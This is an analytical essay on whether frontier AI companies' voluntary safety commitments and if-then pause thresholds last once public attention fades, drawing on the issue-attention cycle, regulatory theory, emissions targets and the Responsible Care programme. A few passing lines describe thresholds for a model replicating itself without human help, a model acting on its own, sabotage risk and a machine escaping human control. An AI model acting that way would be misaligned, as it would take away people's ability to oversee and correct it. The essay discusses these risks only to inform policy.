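# Do voluntary frontier AI safety commitments survive when public attention moves elsewhere?

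## What the companies promised and what counts as survival

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. They set out how the companies will test those models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and misuse and, in some cases, stop work on them. The companies made the main commitments between July 2023 and May 2024, when ChatGPT was less than two years old and warnings of catastrophe from AI appeared regularly in the news. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. No law required the commitments at the time, and few binding rules existed, so the public mostly had to rely on the companies' word. Whether the companies kept their promises after politicians and journalists turned to other subjects depends on what exactly they promised and what counts as breaking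 a promise.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments. The companies would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), covering biological and cyber risks as well as bias. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on every significant new model. The other three commitments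 were looser. The companies would work toward sharing information about risks, prioritise research on harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed up on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

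None of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything. A company could test a model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway.

### If this, then that

The promises that followed had a different structure, which METR had been developing during 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists a limit as the first thing a good policy needs. The limit specifies which observations about a model would show that continuing to build more capable ones is, or might well be, unsafe.

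People now call such promises if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author had helped METR with the idea, gives the example of a company that worries a future model could coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company first sets a capability threshold, which the model crosses if it could give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. For a model that crosses the threshold, safeguards must reliably stop even a determined user from getting such advice and make it highly unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain the weights. If the company cannot manage both, it does not release the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, this pause commitment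 probably means halting development when tests show that a model is getting close to the threshold.

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help amateurs make real weapons. Companies instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that does badly on them could not help make a weapon. Because these tests are imprecise, a careful company triggers its safeguards somewhat before a model reaches the threshold.

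If-then commitments appeal partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive has agreed to little more than testing. But because the commitment is conditional, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company intends to pause until one of its models comes near the threshold.

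### Anthropic, OpenAI and Seoul

Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models available at the time. Level 3 would cover a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

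Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It would test for the next level every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold (effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique). It aimed for tests that gave warning with a sixfold margin, so that a model could not cross the threshold between two rounds of testing. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Such a written promise is unusual for a young company, and it was more concrete than most of what other companies promised in those months.

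OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's capacity to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. A model rated high for weapons if it gave meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology. A new Safety Advisory Group would weigh the evidence and make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate would make the final decision and could do so without the group, but the board could reverse it.

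The broadest promise came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the British and South Korean governments opened a second summit in Seoul. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The list later grew to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025.

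Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The core of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in the policy archive AGORA, is a general if-then commitment. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose those thresholds. It would also describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what process it would follow if a model met or exceeded them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

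Sixteen companies from several continents accepted this strong language, but each set its own thresholds. Outsiders were supposed to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but a company could set one so high that no model would reach it for years. Signatories could also withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who was then leading an international scientific report on AI risks, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* that regulation would have to accompany it.

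### What a competitor clause does

A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. A competitor clause deals with this by letting a company lower its safeguards if rivals go ahead without similar ones. The Carnegie Endowment paper calls it an escape clause and offers sample wording that would let a company stop adhering to its commitments if someone not bound by them is close to building more capable models. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

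The argument has merit, since a pause that only changes which company builds the dangerous model first protects nobody. But the promise then depends on the least careful company in the field. It also depends on the judgement of the company that made it, which decides whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough just when it wants to release a model.

In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic said it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison when it measured how much risk its own model added, so a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. A footnote explained that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic made one exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public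 as far as it could. Neither OpenAI's beta framework nor the Seoul text contained a competitor clause.

### Text, practice and resources

A safety promise can change in its published text, in what the company's staff do, or in the people, money and computing power behind it, and any of these can change without the others.

A company's practice can depart from its written policy before the policy changes. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal, and its new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, but the policy then moved much further in the same direction. Comparing only the two versions of the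 policy would show the longer interval but not the reason for it.

Companies can also do more than their written policies require. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not reach the threshold at which its policy required such a report.

Resources are the hardest of these to see. A company can leave the wording of its policy unchanged while the team that runs the tests shrinks, with no visible effect for some time. The Seoul signatories promised "sufficient resources" without giving a figure, so nobody can hold them to one. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team is a rare exception because it included a number.

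The evidence on wording, practice and resources also differs in quality. The commitments' texts are public and dated, so anyone can compare versions. Much of what outsiders know about practice comes from the companies' own reports, and what they know about resources often comes from former employees. Conclusions about wording can therefore be firmer than conclusions about practice or resources.

### Why a revision is not in itself a breach

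The companies reserved the right to revise nearly all of these documents. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" on the first page. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its policy would evolve, and added in a 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had always intended the policy to be a living document. The Seoul signatories reserved the same right, provided that they explained any changes publicly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), in its December 2025 edition, covers the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then. All twelve provide for updating the policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

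There is a decent case for letting companies revise their tests and safeguards. Nobody in 2023 had much experience testing for dangerous abilities, and the Carnegie Endowment paper warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived in another year or two. A company that finds out its test measures the wrong thing should change the test.

A breach is conduct that violates the text in force at the time. Anthropic's 2023 procedure required board approval for changes, after consultation with a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and changes had to appear in the published policy before they took effect. A company that follows such a procedure can delete its most important promise without committing a breach.

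People disagree about how far the right to revise a policy excuses a company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee on the day of the February 2026 rewrite, says that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably. The point about revision is correct, but the point about rivals fits version 1.0 only loosely, because the emergency clause there concerned a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe, not a commercial competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had also contributed to the impression that it was bound by calling the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support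 for such policies.

The timing of a change matters more here than the procedure behind it. A commitment to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, so loosening a threshold just as one of the company's models reaches it raises suspicion that the same change would not have raised two years earlier.

### Six outcomes

The table gives the terms for what can happen to a promise. The last column uses an invented promise as its example: "We will test every new model for weapons advice and publish the results before release."

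| Outcome | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The text stands and the company does what it promised | Results appear before each release |
| Strengthened | The company makes the promise broader, firmer or easier to check | An outside laboratory must repeat the tests |
| Replaced | The company drops the promise and adopts another aimed at a similar problem | A twice-yearly risk report takes the place of the test results |
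| Weakened | The company makes the promise narrower, vaguer, more conditional or harder to check | The company will publish results "where appropriate" |
| Lapsed | The promise stays on paper, but the company does not carry it out, or does so late | The model comes out and the results follow months later, or never |
| Withdrawn | The company removes the promise and puts nothing in its place | The sentence is missing from the next version |

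The terms apply to individual promises because a new version of a policy often strengthens some promises and weakens others. Any replacement must still be judged on whether it requires more or less of the company than the old promise did. A promise can also end without being withdrawn. The White House commitments would have expired as planned if Congress had passed a law covering the same issues.

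Pause commitments are hard to assess. If no model has reached the threshold, the company has kept its promise only in the sense that it has not yet had to pause. This record is weak evidence of what the company would do if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready.

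## The issue-attention cycle and what it predicts for safety promises

Political scientists have studied for half a century what happens to protective measures after the public stops worrying about the dangers they address. Most of their evidence concerns American laws and government agencies, so it applies only partly to company promises. Much of this work builds on the economist Anthony Downs's essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972).

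### Downs's five stages

Downs asked how long Americans would keep caring about pollution. Their interest in the environment had risen sharply within a few years, much faster than the environment itself had changed. He thought most domestic "crises" followed the same course, which he called the issue-attention cycle, and that it depended more on the public's interest and boredom than on real conditions.

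The cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, when conditions are bad and some experts may be alarmed, but most people have not noticed. Downs called the second stage alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, makes the public aware of the problem, and people become confident that society can solve it fairly soon. In the third stage, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. For example, cars cause smog and congestion, but millions of Americans kept buying them to get around.

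Interest then declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. By this time the public has usually discovered another problem. The old problem enters the last, post-problem stage, in which it gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Governments may set up institutions, programmes and policies while public interest is high, and Downs wrote that these almost always persist and often have some effect after the public has moved on. The problem may also become linked to whatever issue dominates next. He therefore expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention, effort and concern on average than problems the public had yet to discover.

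### How well AI risk fits

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three features. Only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15 percent of the population. The arrangements that cause the suffering significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is.

Severe AI risk fits the point about benefits well, because the models that might one day help someone make a weapon are the same ones that customers pay for and investors finance. It fits the point about suffering less neatly. The catastrophes that the companies' frameworks address have not happened, so hardly anyone has personal experience that would keep them thinking about the risk, but a catastrophe on that scale could harm far more than a minority.

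Downs's point about excitement hardly fits AI. A machine escaping human control makes a more exciting story than poor public transport, and journalists can tell it again with each new model. Downs was also describing problems that had usually been worse before the public noticed them, whereas the risk from AI grows as models become more capable. New events could therefore draw attention back more often than they did for poverty or public transport, so attention to AI risk will probably come in a series of surges rather than a single rise and fall.

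### What 2,071 reorganisations show

Downs based his theory on his own reading of American politics, without quantitative data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government. They also noticed that Downs had not made clear whether the public realises the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. The order matters because if a programme already exists when enthusiasm fades, its staff and beneficiaries will defend it.

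They used the *U.S. Government Manual* to record each creation, replacement or abolition of a federal organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted the resulting 2,071 changes by decade into fifteen policy areas and a remainder. They tracked organisations rather than budgets because a budget can grow through inertia, while somebody has to decide to open or close an office. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s with the New Deal, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s.

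Peters and Hogwood measured public concern using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Twelve of the policy areas came up in the answers. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as concern in seven of them and in the decade after in four. Welfare was the only area where activity peaked before concern. The match was looser for newly created organisations alone, which peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, later in four and earlier in three. During the Second World War, Gallup often asked about the most important problem "other than winning the war", so Peters and Hogwood relied partly on common sense to date the peak of concern about defence.

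Their best-known result supports Downs's claim about the last stage. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. The tables give some reason for caution about this figure, because the decades differ in length. "The 1930s" start in March 1933, and "the 1970s" run to the middle of 1982. Transport is one of the five areas said to have gained, but it had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade and 1.8 after it. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, fell from about 2.3 changes a year to 1.5. Defence and welfare did rise a great deal. Higher activity after a peak therefore seems common but not universal.

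The figures on replacement are stronger. Peters and Hogwood distinguished three fates for an organisation founded during a surge of interest: maintenance, in which it keeps the same task; termination, in which the government abolishes it without replacing it; and succession, in which one or more new bodies with a similar purpose replace it. Their tables contain 786 new organisations and 973 successions, which leaves at most 312 terminations, so successions outnumbered terminations by at least three to one. In commerce, successions rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s, as the government reorganised the bodies created under the New Deal.

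Fading interest is one possible reason for such rearrangement. Peters and Hogwood give four others: the problem has gone away, the government has to repair mistakes it made in its hurry, it has to replace the body in charge before it can develop a policy, or political priorities have changed. An organisation can also change its policy without changing its structure, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it adopted a new approach to the environment.

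The study groups its data by decade, so a peak in public concern in 1961 and a peak in the government's response in 1969 would count as simultaneous, as they would if the dates were reversed. Every AI safety promise from July 2023 to the end of 2026 would fall into a single decade, along with every rise and fall in attention. The study supports a loose link between public concern and what governments build, but it cannot show how many months after the public loses interest protections are lost.

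### The agency that was supposed to last

Downs's example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration created in 1964 to run its War on Poverty. The office still existed in 1972, and many of its programmes had done well with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively.

LaRochelle (2023) recounts in *A Mission Without Precedent* that President Nixon tried to abolish the office in 1973 and failed. In 1974 it became the Community Services Administration, which the Reagan administration closed on 30 September 1981. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, this was a succession followed by a termination, so anyone counting in 1975 would have recorded the office as a survivor.

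Boredom explains little of this, because the office had opponents almost from the start, while poverty was still a prominent issue. In 1966 its director asked for $3.5 billion and the administration for $1.75 billion. Congress appropriated $1.6 billion for poverty programmes and reserved some of it for particular uses. LaRochelle attributes the final closure to a more confident conservative movement and to better management of the closure itself. Nixon's attempt was haphazard and openly political, while Reagan gave the job to an experienced administrator. A change of government can thus close an institution long after the public has stopped watching, in which case the timing of the closure reflects the election more than the loss of attention.

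### How rules decay

An agency can also continue to exist after it stops doing what its founders intended. The political scientist Marver Bernstein described this as a four-phase life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). During gestation, organised groups press for a law, which usually gives the new commission a vague mandate. In its youth, the commission is aggressive and has the public's attention. In maturity, as the reasons for creating it receive less attention, it settles into routine and struggles to get money from the legislature without help from the industry it regulates. In old age, it protects the status quo and falls behind with its work, until a scandal brings it new duties and the cycle starts again.

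The life cycle theory is plausible and was influential, but it did poorly when researchers tested it. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight regulatory agencies over their whole lifetimes. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose political support, come under their industry's control or become more rigid. Weingast (1978) compared several agencies' budgets with the predictions of different theories. His results, which he called tentative, ruled out the life cycle theory because groups other than the regulated producers visibly influenced the budgets.

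The age of a safety commitment is, on its own, a poor reason to expect it to weaken. Bernstein complained in a later article, *The Regulatory Process*, that hardly anyone had studied regulation empirically. The article also points out that companies sometimes share a regulator's aims, since no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. An AI company likewise has its own reasons to stop its model from helping a terrorist, whether or not anyone is watching.

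In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a better explanation for finance. He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, well-funded groups usually beat large, scattered ones, as banks usually beat investors and taxpayers. A crisis briefly reverses the advantage because it gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the angry majority, and they pass a strong law. When the crisis subsides, the banks regain their influence. Regulators implement the law half-heartedly, then enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee calls this pattern the regulatory sine curve.

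In this account, practice weakens before the text of the statute changes, so anyone who reads only the statute will notice the retreat late.

Coffee's main case in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He reports that regulators drafted elaborate rules on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted any. Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. American regulation after the 1929 crash had survived largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank stayed that way for a few years at most.

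Coffee gives several reasons for the difference. Few people understand rules meant to prevent the collapse of a whole financial system, and the 2008 crisis had no villain as clear as those of 1929. Almost everyone likes easy credit, which these rules restrict. Nobody gets emotional about the exact leverage ratio of a large bank. Most of these reasons also apply to AI safety frameworks, which have technical thresholds and benefits that nobody can see.

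Europe reformed less than the United States after 2008 but also rolled back far less. Coffee suggests this is because no single party or election can redirect the European Commission, which slows both reform and its reversal.

His account has weaknesses as a theory of attention. He blames much of the risk-taking before 2008 on competition, because banks were afraid to fall behind their rivals, and competition continues after newspapers lose interest. He also accepts that lawmakers in a hurry can go too far. The original $50 billion line was probably too low, and an auditing rule from 2002 cost small companies too much, so some of the later loosening was a sensible correction. Other scholars of American finance disagree that regulation rises and then falls. They think rules accumulate from one crisis to the next because the checks and balances of American government make crisis laws very hard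 to repeal. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept commercial banks out of underwriting securities, partly supports both views, since regulators loosened it gradually in the 1980s but Congress did not repeal it until 1999.

### Criticisms and the thermostat

Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) criticize Downs for ignoring how links between issues can raise or suppress attention, dividing the cycle into too many stages, and overlooking how new institutions can sustain attention. Links between issues matter for AI because worries about jobs or chatbots for children may draw attention away from catastrophic risk, or may revive attention to it as part of a general unease about the technology. Total news coverage of AI is therefore a bad measure of attention to AI risk. Institutions matter too, because a framework that requires regular risk reports keeps giving journalists something to write about.

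Attention does not always fall back. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that media coverage of climate change went through repeated cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to its earlier low levels.

The thermostatic model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995, explains fading concern differently. People want a certain level of protection, and their demand for more is the gap between that level and the one they think they have. When the government acts, the gap shrinks and so does the demand, much as a heater switches off in a warm room. If protection goes past the level people want, they want less of it. Johnson and colleagues (2005) found something similar in American states, where public concern fell when environmental policy came with a real reduction in water pollution.

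Downs and Wlezien would explain the same quiet period differently. For Downs, people have become discouraged or bored while the problem remains, and they may stay that way when protections weaken. On Wlezien's thermostatic view, people are quiet because they are satisfied, so weaker protections should make them worry again. If the companies' promises of 2023 and 2024 calmed the public, that calm does not show that people had stopped caring.

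But the thermostatic model assumes that the public can tell when something has changed. People can sometimes see or smell a polluted river, but hardly anyone outside the field knows when a company has changed the definition of a capability threshold. The correction the model describes would then come only after an accident, or after a journalist or former employee explained the change. For promises like these, the two theories may be hard to tell apart in practice.

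### Why a company's promise may fade faster

A government agency has defences that most company promises lack. It is established by statute, and repealing a statute takes a legislative majority. It has its own budget and staff. Over time it also gains what Peters and Hogwood call clients, people who receive something from the agency, often have a right to be consulted about changes, and would notice a loss.

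Nearly all of the corresponding protections for an AI safety promise lie inside the company that made it. The first policies of Anthropic and OpenAI gave the final say to each company's own leaders. A safety team gets its computing power from the same company that wants to train and sell the next model. The people whom a promise protects from a future catastrophe do not know who they are, so they cannot organise as clients.

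Employees come closest to playing that part. Researchers who joined a company because of its promises have a reason to defend them, and they understand the details. The strongest action they can take is to resign publicly, which may attract attention but also leaves one fewer person inside the company to defend the promises.

Coffee's comparison with Europe supports the same conclusion. Rules are loosened slowly when many independent bodies must agree. Banks that wanted Dodd-Frank loosened had to persuade Congress or a regulator, but an AI company that wants a looser safety policy needs agreement from only a few people, mostly inside the company. Because so few people had to agree, the companies wrote their frameworks quickly, and they can rewrite them just as quickly.

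A company may keep a promise even after public attention fades because business customers ask about it, because it helps with hiring, or because breaking it would invite legislation. Many promises also cost little to keep. Publishing a report on a new model, for example, is cheap compared with delaying the model. If Downs was right that enthusiasm fails when people learn what a solution costs, the cheap promises should outlast the expensive ones, and a commitment to pause should be most at risk when it is about to apply. Pledges in other industries are a closer comparison here than federal agencies because those pledges also weren't backed by statutes.

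### Predictions that can fail

| Prediction | Where it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening clusters after attention to AI risk falls | Downs, Coffee | Companies weaken promises at a steady rate, or mostly while attention is high or rising |
| Companies merge or replace safety teams more often than they abolish them | Peters and Hogwood | Most closed teams have no successor working on the same risks |
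| Promises and safety work stay above their level before the surge | Downs, Peters and Hogwood | Companies go back to having no published limits and no staff for severe risks |
| Renewed attention brings renewed promises | Downs, the thermostatic model | Attention surges and companies add nothing, or go on weakening |

The prediction about clustering bears most directly on whether fading attention causes the weakening, but it is also the easiest to fit to the evidence after the fact. Downs didn't say how long his stages last, so almost any revision comes "after" some fall in attention if researchers can choose the fall afterwards. To test the prediction fairly on the AI companies, they have to choose the measure of attention and the time window first. They also have to account for the small sample, since a handful of companies have revised their frameworks only a few times each.

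Other explanations imply different timing. If competition drives the changes, companies should loosen their rules around the time that rivals release strong models. If capability thresholds drive them, each company should loosen its rules as its own models approach those thresholds, regardless of press coverage. If a change of government drives them, companies under that government should change their rules at about the same time. If companies are simply learning from experience, they should tighten some rules and loosen others, and cite test results as reasons. These causes can also work together. A company under pressure from a rival may find it easier to loosen its rules when public attention is low.

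The prediction about teams depends on what counts as a successor. Companies can reorganise quickly, and when a safety team's members are spread across product groups, the team has a successor only if someone still does its work with comparable staff and computing power. The history of the Office of Economic Opportunity is also a reason to check again some years later.

The floor is a very low bar because AI companies had published almost nothing before the surge about when they would stop. The twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 already clear it on paper. A stricter test would be whether the surviving promises still require a company to do anything expensive that it would not have done anyway.

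It is hard to tell whether public attention leads companies to renew their promises, because the promises also attract attention. A summit like the one in Seoul produces signatures and headlines on the same day. Attention can count as the cause only if it rose before the promises were renewed, and for a reason the companies did not arrange.

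## What happened to voluntary pledges in other industries

Companies in other industries have also made safety and environmental promises that no law required, and researchers have followed some of these promises for decades. Almost a third of the companies that set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 stopped reporting on them without announcing a result. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme still exists, but researchers have found little sign that it reduced pollution. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO still operates, and American nuclear plants have become much safer since it was founded.

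### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

An emissions target is easier to check than most promises because it has a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines what became of the targets that companies had set for 2020. Companies had announced these targets over many years, rather than in response to a single disaster.

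The researchers used surveys by CDP, which collects companies' reports on their emissions and climate plans. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. This left 1,041 companies, which produced about 5 percent of the world's annual emissions. They had promised an average cut of about 24 percent.

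Of these companies, 633 (61 percent) met their targets, 88 (8.5 percent) missed them, and 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on them before meeting them. The count somewhat overstates success because the study treats a company that met one target and silently dropped another as successful, and leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones for later years. The airline Finnair is an example in Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention its target for that year, but it had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Other companies probably dropped a target because they expected to miss it. Jiang and colleagues could work out the results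 for targets to cut total emissions, and 63 percent of those that disappeared would have failed. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020.

The more demanding targets did not fail more often, although Downs's account suggests that promises last longer when they are easier to keep. But targets disappeared more often in industries with high emissions, where cuts are likely to be harder. Among energy companies, about 39 percent of targets disappeared, while only two companies reported a failure.

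Only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets got any news coverage for it, and all three (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found news stories about 48 of the successes and none about targets that disappeared. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 acknowledged the miss.

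Investors hardly reacted either. Share prices and trading volumes did not respond significantly in the days around the publication of the results, and shareholders did not file significantly more environmental proposals at the companies that had missed their targets. Environmental ratings mostly stayed the same, even though announcing a target had earlier brought companies better ratings and friendlier press.

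Two of the failures did make headlines. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 percent worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2 percent worse, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are too few to establish that the articles caused any of this. If they did, companies that let a target drop out of their reports escaped a penalty that fell on those that admitted failure.

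Some evidence suggests that attention helps. Companies whose emissions got more press coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often, and companies in countries with a freer press were less likely to miss or drop targets. These are only correlations, and companies that get a lot of coverage may differ in other ways, such as size. However, companies dropped targets more often in countries that required them to disclose environmental information. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there felt more pressure to succeed, which made quietly dropping a target less damaging than missing it. Outside pressure may therefore lead companies to hide failures instead of meeting their targets.

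### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Accidents like this hurt the whole chemical industry, because the public did not distinguish between companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries like this one, where citizens and government see the companies as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

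The US chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care program at the end of the 1980s and required all its members to take part. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American programme had six codes with more than a hundred management practices, but it set no limits on how much pollution a company could release, and each company chose its own targets. Under the pollution code, companies were expected to keep reducing waste, and a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. One board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a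 company that persistently ignored the codes, but it did not expel any in the first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the reports of toxic releases that federal law already required chemical plants to file, covering 3,606 plants at about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's releases with what would be normal for its size and type of production.

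The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler versions of the analysis. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

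The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their early emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were.

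Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to account for companies choosing whether to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to undoing nearly four years of that decline.

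The programme may have done better on accidents, at least at first. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites evidence that members had fewer accidents than other companies between 1988 and 2001, but its own similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 found no difference. Perhaps members made more effort while Bhopal was a recent memory. But other companies may also have caught up without members becoming less safe, and American workplace regulators had introduced new rules to prevent chemical accidents in 1992.

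### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care also required companies to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992, a campaign group telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about these policies. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information. Most plants therefore failed to provide what the programme required in both years, but the two results may not measure quite the same thing, so it is hard to say whether the plants had become less open.

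The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these were not audits. In 2002 it decided to require certification by independent auditors, starting in 2005. All members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

The association strengthened its promise almost two decades after Bhopal, so a new wave of alarm about that disaster cannot explain the change. Quality Digest gives other reasons. In 1988, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond what regulation required, but by 2002 only 25 percent did, because the law had caught up. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and hardly anyone outside the industry gave the companies credit for taking part. The association therefore strengthened its promise partly because the public was paying little attention to the programme.

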